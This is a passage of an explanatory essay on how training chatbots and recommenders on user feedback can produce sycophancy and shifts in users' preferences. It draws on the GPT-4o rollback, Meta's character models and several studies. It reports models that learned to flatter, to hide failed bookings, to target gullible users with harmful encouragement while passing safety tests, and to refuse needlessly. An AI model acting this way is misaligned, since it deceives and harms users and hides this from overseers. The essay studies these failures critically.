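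However, the goodbyes can't explain most of the rise in hearts. If goodbyes kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, the extra ones would have raised the total by only about 2%. The rest probably came from a change in tone, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher ended with reassurance and a list of resources. That reply may have earned more hearts, but someone who wanted to talk might have preferred the question.

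Han and colleagues treat the 16% fall in helpfulness as a loss and favour the version with the lower weight. But the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on raters' opinions, so the fall need not be a loss if users' reactions are better evidence. Han and colleagues also warn that hearts alone would mainly capture a positive tone. One remedy they suggest is to reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which would give the raters' judgement priority over the users'.

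### Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper's stated goal is to increase engagement, which it measures as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all.

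Depth can mislead on its own. If 100 people send 10 messages a week and another 100 send 50, the average is 30. If half of the lighter users then leave, the average rises to about 37, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both measures in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some changes probably served users well. Needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and characters broke their instructions less often. Other changes are harder to judge, such as one version's ability to send pictures that users had not asked for, which helped raise breadth by 2.1%.

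The goal was engagement, and most of the reward came from a model trained on the judgements of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They decided that several biases made these models unsuitable as a direct reward.

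| What users do | What training on it could encourage |
|---|---|
| Skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common | Flattery and farewells |
| Give thumbs-up at different rates in, say, romantic role-play and image generation | Scores that depend on the kind of conversation, not the quality of the reply |
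| Show in earlier messages whether they are satisfied | Scores that depend on the mood of the conversation, not the latest reply |

The bias towards farewells matches what happened with hearts. The bias against questions could do just as much harm. Asking the student with the homework problem what she wanted could help a chatbot choose between a hint and a solution, but training on thumbs-up would discourage it from asking. The researchers used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose which replies to include in training examples.

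Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases. Before each release, the team calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users' conversations but only 43.7% on those from internal conversations. When users tried it, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

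Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the model into areas where the reward model was unreliable, which is the overoptimization that theory predicts. They now try to keep win rates below 65% and treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. The 65% limit is based on one failure, so there is little reason to trust the exact number. The gap is probably the more useful sign, because a real improvement should appear in both sets of conversations.

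Correcting the reward model isn't always enough either. Version 12 had used many more emojis, so the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot seems to have copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation and then exaggerated it.

The team recognized version 12 as a failure because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement while leaving users lonelier would have looked like a success. The other checks they describe, which cover safety, refusals, tone and general ability, could reveal some harms but not increased loneliness.

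### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

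In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the episode for *The New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers produced many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful, of which one known internally as HH stood out. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users quickly complained. One user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal cafe, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

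OpenAI's own account and the newspaper's agree on the main events, but differ on details that affect how avoidable the mistake looks.

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Did users in the A/B test like the update? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they return more often? | Lists usage patterns among its metrics but gives no result | Yes, daily, according to four employees |
| Did testers think the model felt off? | Yes, some did | Yes, according to a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
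| Did testers identify sycophancy? | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it, according to three employees |
| Was the restored version better? | Yes, it was "more balanced" | It was also sycophantic |

Both accounts of the testers' warning may be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but never raised it as a formal objection. But if they did identify it, the company's leaders had more than a vague feeling to consider.

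OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some support to the claim about the restored version when he posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, those updates included the version OpenAI went back to, which it kept because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

The cause is also not fully certain. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later, more cautious account said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but neither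 account describes a test that isolated their effect.

Before the release, OpenAI trusted the A/B test's numbers from real users over the testers' impression. But a good A/B result couldn't show that the testers' concern was unfounded, because a flattering model should do well in an A/B test if people enjoy flattery.

Suppose 10% of promising updates are too sycophantic to release. Suppose also that 80% of these succeed in A/B tests, compared with 50% of other updates. Success in an A/B test raises the probability that an update is too sycophantic from 10% to 15%. Now suppose testers object to 60% of the overly sycophantic updates and 10% of the others. If they object to an update that succeeded in its A/B test, the probability rises to 52%. Including more users in the A/B test would not change this, because the problem is what the test measures, not its precision.

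OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight if its testers often raised false alarms. If they objected to half of all harmless updates, their objection would raise the probability that an update was harmful only from 15% to 18%. A small team with a veto could also block changes that most users would welcome, which is one reason to learn from users. A company can judge how much weight testers' objections deserve only if it has a record of past objections and how those updates turned out.

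OpenAI could also have delayed the release and tested for sycophancy directly. Its release process included no such test, although according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a moderate risk would have justified a short delay. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider an early trial for volunteers, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

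### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy harms ordinary users and whether those users like it. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

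Reddit's users may not be typical, and both they and the models had only one side's account of each dispute. But the pattern also held for more than 6,000 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares people who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

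| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, eight-turn conversation (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

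People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. In the two experiments that varied only the chatbot's behaviour and style, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Some described a chatbot that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "honest". A developer who judged the two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would therefore choose the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to apologize.

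The experiments had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how the effects of endorsement and criticism differ, but not whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, soon after a single exchange. The experiments are strong evidence that users can prefer advice that makes them less willing to make amends, but weaker evidence about how their relationships turn out.

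The endorsement is sometimes right for the user. Some people apologize too readily, and a Reddit vote isn't proof of who was at fault in someone's marriage. But a bad endorsement also harms the other person in the conflict, who can't rate the reply.

Giving replies a friendlier, more human style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so warmth does not seem to have caused the harm. This suggests that a developer could remove unwarranted endorsement and keep the friendly tone, though the Meta experiment shows that users' reactions can reward tone too.

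### Return visits as a measure of success

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says that it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

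The first part of this improves on counting minutes because someone who understands their lab results and closes the app rightly counts as a success. Return visits are also a reasonable measure for many tasks, since few people keep using a tool that gives them bad code.

But sycophancy may also increase return visits, in which case they aren't evidence that a chatbot has stopped flattering people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy made people say they were more likely to return.

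Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) raises another doubt. In autumn 2024, the researchers studied whether ChatGPT's more humanlike voice mode affected people's emotional well-being. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used the chatbot daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference, but that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

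This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may turn to it more, and some may feel better for it. But OpenAI's reasoning has a problem either way. If heavy use harms people, more return visits can mean more harm, and if unhappy people use the chatbot more, a rise in visits may reflect greater need rather than a more useful product.

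A small group of users can also move the average. Suppose 900 users open a chatbot 3 days a week and 100 lonely users open it 5 days a week. If the lonely users start opening it 6.6 days a week and nobody else changes, the average number of daily users rises by 5%. The company would see usage grow, even though nine in ten users found the chatbot no more useful than before.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff of intense competition and said that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A target for daily users gives staff a reason to favour whatever brings people back, and OpenAI had seen six months earlier that sycophancy could do this. OpenAI could also try to reach the target by making ChatGPT more useful, and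 it describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

OpenAI could avoid some of this by separating kinds of use. A return visit to debug a program is better evidence of value than another late-night conversation with the chatbot about the same argument with a partner. For personal conversations like that, a survey some weeks later would be more informative than a count of visits. OpenAI says it is working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment.

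### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. Altman later announced that ChatGPT could be friendly again, and OpenAI let customers choose among several personalities. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, and users protested again.

The protesters' complaint was better evidence than a thumbs-up in several ways, though it would be easy to dismiss them as people hooked on flattery. Many had used the model for months, on good days and bad. They had also compared it with a replacement, which someone who rates a single reply doesn't do. Protesting takes more effort than pressing a button, and the protesters had had time to think about the preference they were stating.

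Some of what they valued was probably real. Nearly every account of user value includes comfort and enjoyment, and a person can value a model's familiar conversational style without believing everything the model says. Losing a companion can hurt whether or not it gave good advice. The finding that heavy users fared worse on average doesn't refute them, since it doesn't show that any particular user would be better off without the model.

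The protests are good evidence that the protesters valued the model, but weaker evidence that its advice was good for them. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic advice more and often thought it objective, so some users may not have been able to see what was wrong with it. People the model had harmed were also less likely to campaign for its return, and some of the worst cases involved users in a mental health crisis.

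The strongest version of their complaint is that OpenAI trained a model to be likeable, let people become attached to it, and then took it away. Even if OpenAI was right to retire GPT-4o, that history gave it a duty to make the change less painful, for instance by giving long notice and helping people recreate the tone they missed. OpenAI could also have used the retirement to find out whether users were better or worse off without the model, by removing it on randomly chosen dates for different users and asking all of them about their lives before and after.

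### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers now treat sycophancy as a safety problem. Anthropic discusses it alongside suicide and self-harm in describing how it protects users' well-being. Companies also report on it in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

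That caveat points to a risk of overcorrection. Suppose a model criticizes all 50 flawed business plans in a test. It will get a perfect score for avoiding flattery. If developers add 50 sound plans and the model criticizes those too, it will be right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. A company that tests only for flattery could therefore mistake a model that criticizes everything for an honest one.

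In October 2025, OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance, which checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, and warns that the results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

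Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that covers user well-being and other subjects.

Outside researchers also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had studied heavy use found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but less reliable when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

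The evidence supports the claim that newer models flatter less than their predecessors, at least in their developers' tests. It is weaker evidence of how much they still flatter. Most of the companies' results compare a model with an earlier one from the same company, and each company writes its own tests, so the results don't show whether Claude or ChatGPT is more sycophantic. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiments on current models would give a more direct answer, because those experiments measure how replies affect people as well as the content of the replies.

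## Feedback from people whom the system has influenced

A feed or chatbot that someone uses every day can change what they want, which makes their feedback harder to interpret. Training a system to get good feedback rewards it for serving users' preferences, but also for changing those preferences into ones that are easier to serve, and the clicks and ratings look the same in both cases.

Suppose a video app is running out of good cooking videos for a man who loves them. It could search harder for cooking videos, or it could get him interested in poker, for which it has plenty of good videos. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences bring in more engagement than others, either because more content suits them or because the people who hold them react more strongly. An algorithm that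 optimizes engagement over a long period can shift users toward those preferences without anyone at the company intending it.

### Four ways to acquire an interest

The man could come to spend an hour a night on poker videos in at least four ways.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning | Tutorials teach him the game, and he starts to enjoy strategy that he couldn't follow before |
| Persuasion | A video argues that poker is good practice in judging probabilities, and he thinks it over and agrees |
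| Habit formation | Autoplay runs poker videos for several evenings, and he now opens the app after dinner without deciding to |
| Manipulation | The app shows him mostly winners, so he wrongly believes that most players make money |

His viewing log and ratings could be identical in all four cases. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by how they work. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

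Definitions of manipulation vary, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes four features they can draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An app that shows mostly videos of winners because they get more clicks has an incentive to mislead the man. It misleads him covertly and may cost him money, though perhaps nobody intended this. The incentive is the most useful of the four to examine when choosing a feedback signal, because that choice helps create it.

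### Initial, current and final preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Models of reinforcement learning usually score every action with one fixed reward function. In their model, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgments. The system's actions can change that state.

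Let r(a, θ) be the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. Suppose the system takes actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>T</sub> while the person passes through states θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub>. A designer could add up the scores using the person's initial, current or final preferences:

initial: r(a<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) + r(a<sub>2</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + r(a<sub>T</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>)

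current: r(a<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) + r(a<sub>2</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + r(a<sub>T</sub>, θ<sub>T</sub>)

final: r(a<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>T</sub>) + r(a<sub>2</sub>, θ<sub>T</sub>) + … + r(a<sub>T</sub>, θ<sub>T</sub>)

Suppose the man values a week of cooking videos at 5 and a week of poker videos at 1. After two weeks of only poker videos, he values a week of them at 8. He may keep valuing them that highly, or in week 10 he may add up his poker losses and decide that every week of poker videos was worth −3. The totals for ten weeks are as follows.

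| Preferences used | Cooking throughout | Poker, and he comes to love it | Poker, and he comes to regret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Current | 50 | 66 | 55 |
| Final | 50 | 80 | −30 |

A system that maximizes the initial score will never introduce him to poker, even if he would love it. A system that maximizes the current score will introduce him even if he will regret it, because seven enjoyable weeks outweigh the dull start and the bad end. The final score favours poker only if he comes to love it, which seems right, but this depends on him regretting it before the scoring period ends. If he added up his losses in week 11 instead, the final score would be 80, and poker would look like a success. The system could also get that 80 by keeping him from noticing his losses.

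Carroll and colleagues expect the final rule to give a system the most freedom to influence people, because it leaves out what those people thought beforehand. The researchers consider ordinary RLHF similar to this rule, because raters judge replies in retrospect. A recommender that learns to maximize clicks over a long period follows something closer to the current rule, while a developer who learns someone's preferences once and then optimizes for them uses an approach closer to the initial rule.

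Using initial preferences doesn't prevent unwanted influence either. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. A system that follows his initial preferences won't turn him into one if he starts using it before he believes. If he starts using it afterwards, it will keep him a believer and draw him back if he begins to lose interest. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there however unhappy he became.

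Planning less far ahead prevents some kinds of influence but not others. Bob gives his first conspiracy video a score of −100 and each later one a score of 100. Under the current rule, converting him gives the system a higher total score only if it plans at least three steps ahead. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

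The paper compares eight rules, and each one either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. Mathematics alone can't settle which influence is acceptable, because Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who comes to love classical music. A designer also has to know how the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar argument about moral judgements. A developer might follow a change that reflects well-formed views, but ignore one that arose because people had stopped considering all the information.

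### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from users whose ratings reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

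| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first risky act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after the user goes ahead | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
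| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the advice setting has the full loop, in which the model changes what users do and then benefits from their later ratings. In the other settings, it mainly exploits wishes or blind spots the users already have.

Most people who talk to a therapist would not reward encouragement to use drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could also do this when the background information contained some other cue instead of gullibility.

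Training favours this split because the 2% give good ratings to encouragement and the 98% give them to sensible advice. A model that treated everyone the same way would lose good ratings from one group, while a model that can tell the groups apart gets good ratings from both.

The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. But it improved the models' scores on public safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have mistaken a harmful model for a safer one.

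The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses, the trained model scored the same as the original. Running more of these tests would not help, because their prompts lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could instead test the model on conversations like those in its training data, but outsiders usually can't see that data.

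Experiments with simulated users can show that training will find a weakness in the feedback if one exists, but not how many real people have that weakness, how easily a chatbot could recognize them, or whether its encouragement would change what they do. The researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulation and acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users with these weaknesses would be enough to cause the problem, and that a trial with real people would be costly and might be unethical.

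The study also cites the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but later criticism of the experiment's training code weakens this evidence. The GPT-4o update is better evidence that real ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a model will single out vulnerable users. The study's own models had at most 27 billion parameters. More capable models may resist such training better, but they may also be better at recognizing whom they can exploit.

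### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Field experiments can measure how much systems change people's opinions, at least on politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter of the participants had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

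Switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, an estimate precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither change had a detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or well-being.

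The difference may arise because people who switched the algorithm on began to follow accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would keep appearing even if people later switched the algorithm off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

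Following an account is one of the clearest signals a user can give, but here the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. An operator that trains on follows is therefore learning partly from its own earlier influence. It could miss that influence if it only tests switching the algorithm off for people who have already used it. The 2020 test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, but this may be only because the algorithm had already influenced users before it was switched off. To detect such influence, the comparison group would need to include people who had not yet used the algorithm.

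The effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also come from one platform in one summer. They show that the feed influenced users, but not necessarily that it manipulated them, since some may have found arguments they would endorse on reflection.

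### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that covertly argued with its users. The 3,160 American participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

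The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The effect was small partly because 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did come up, the assistant typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But frequency doesn't seem to fully explain the small effect. People whose earlier conversations had more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few openings, yet their opinions changed no more.

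These results help reconcile two other papers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. In ordinary use, few people have the long, focused conversations that make AI systems so persuasive.

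Users also noticed the hidden persuasion to some extent. They rated the assistant as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations). Training on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to discourage this kind of influence.

But the assistant was following an instruction to push an opinion that the researchers had chosen. Nothing about training on feedback would lead a system to favour any particular view of basic income. The system would be more likely to learn forms of influence that users reward, such as telling them they are right. The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many minds with a hidden instruction, but weak evidence about influence that users enjoy.

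### Vulnerable users and long exposure

As with surveys of well-being, a small average can hide a large effect on a few users. The average here would be the same if 2% of people had moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else had moved. About 1,150 people in the hidden persuasion group completed the final survey, so 2% would be 23 people, too few to detect by comparing subgroups. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than those who had not (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

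Whether a large shift in a few people is worse than a slight shift in everyone depends on what changes. A slight shift among all voters could decide a close election, but a large shift in a few people is more dangerous if it leads them to stop taking medication. To detect such a large shift, researchers would have to recruit many people at particular risk. Giving these people a harmful chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could give a random half of them a more cautious version than the one already on the market.

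Whether small effects add up over years depends on how quickly they fade. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift remained three weeks later. If people had such a conversation every three weeks, and each one added the same amount while the earlier effects kept fading at that rate, the total shift would level off at

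0.168 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.42

That is two and a half times the effect of one conversation, but far less than if the effects of a year of conversations simply added up. Even this estimate may be too high, because the hidden persuasion about basic income showed no clear growth from week to week. Influence that changes someone's surroundings may last longer than repeated argument. For example, someone who follows an activist on X can keep seeing their posts for years. Neither experiment exposed people for more than about eight weeks, and neither measured emotional reliance on a chatbot, which could take longer to develop.

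### Penalizing changes in preference

Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest that operators predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The operator trains a model on past data to predict how people's preferences will develop under different feeds, then penalizes the recommender for changes that depart from "safe shifts", which are changes the designers trust not to be a problem. The paper offers two baselines, the preferences users started with and those they would have developed from a feed of random items.

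The researchers tested this on simulated users. They scored each item a user chose by how engaging it would be under three sets of preferences, and trained the penalized recommender to maximize the sum of these scores.

| Preferences used to score the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
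| Those the user would have had with a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but users got items they would also have liked at the start, or without the recommender's influence. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that the recommender could gain by shifting preferences. With real people, an operator would also face the inversion problem.

The baselines are also open to dispute. A penalty based on initial preferences counts against poker equally whether the man comes to love it or regret it, and the paper warns against trying to keep people's preferences static. A random feed isn't neutral, because it mostly shows whatever producers make most of. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, which an algorithm may already have influenced. A baseline for a chatbot is even harder to choose, because someone without one might ask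 a friend, search the web or keep the problem to themselves.

The most cautious rule in the 2024 paper lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Under the man's initial preferences, poker scores 10 and cooking videos score 50, so if doing nothing leaves him with the videos, the rule excludes poker and he never finds out that he would love it.

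Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They would instead limit how much a system may shift someone's preferences and require that the person endorse the result afterwards. Because that endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, a system could obtain it by shaping the person's verdict. The limit makes this harder, but someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow.

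Operators have an interest in choosing a baseline that makes their current product look harmless. A regulator that chose one for everybody would in effect decide how citizens' tastes should develop. Users have a better claim to choose, and could say in advance which changes they would welcome. The man might be glad to discover new music but not want the app to interest him in gambling. Users can't foresee every interest they would be grateful for, so their choices would work better as limits on particular risks than as a complete baseline.

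Developers can also restrict a system's methods without deciding what people should want. For example, a rule against misleading users about their chances of winning would protect a poker player without anyone deciding whether he should like poker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change people's beliefs or behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

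Such rules are easier to apply to a chatbot than to a feed, which can mislead people through its selection of videos even when each video is accurate. The tests also need to include people who seem vulnerable, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with nearly everyone else.
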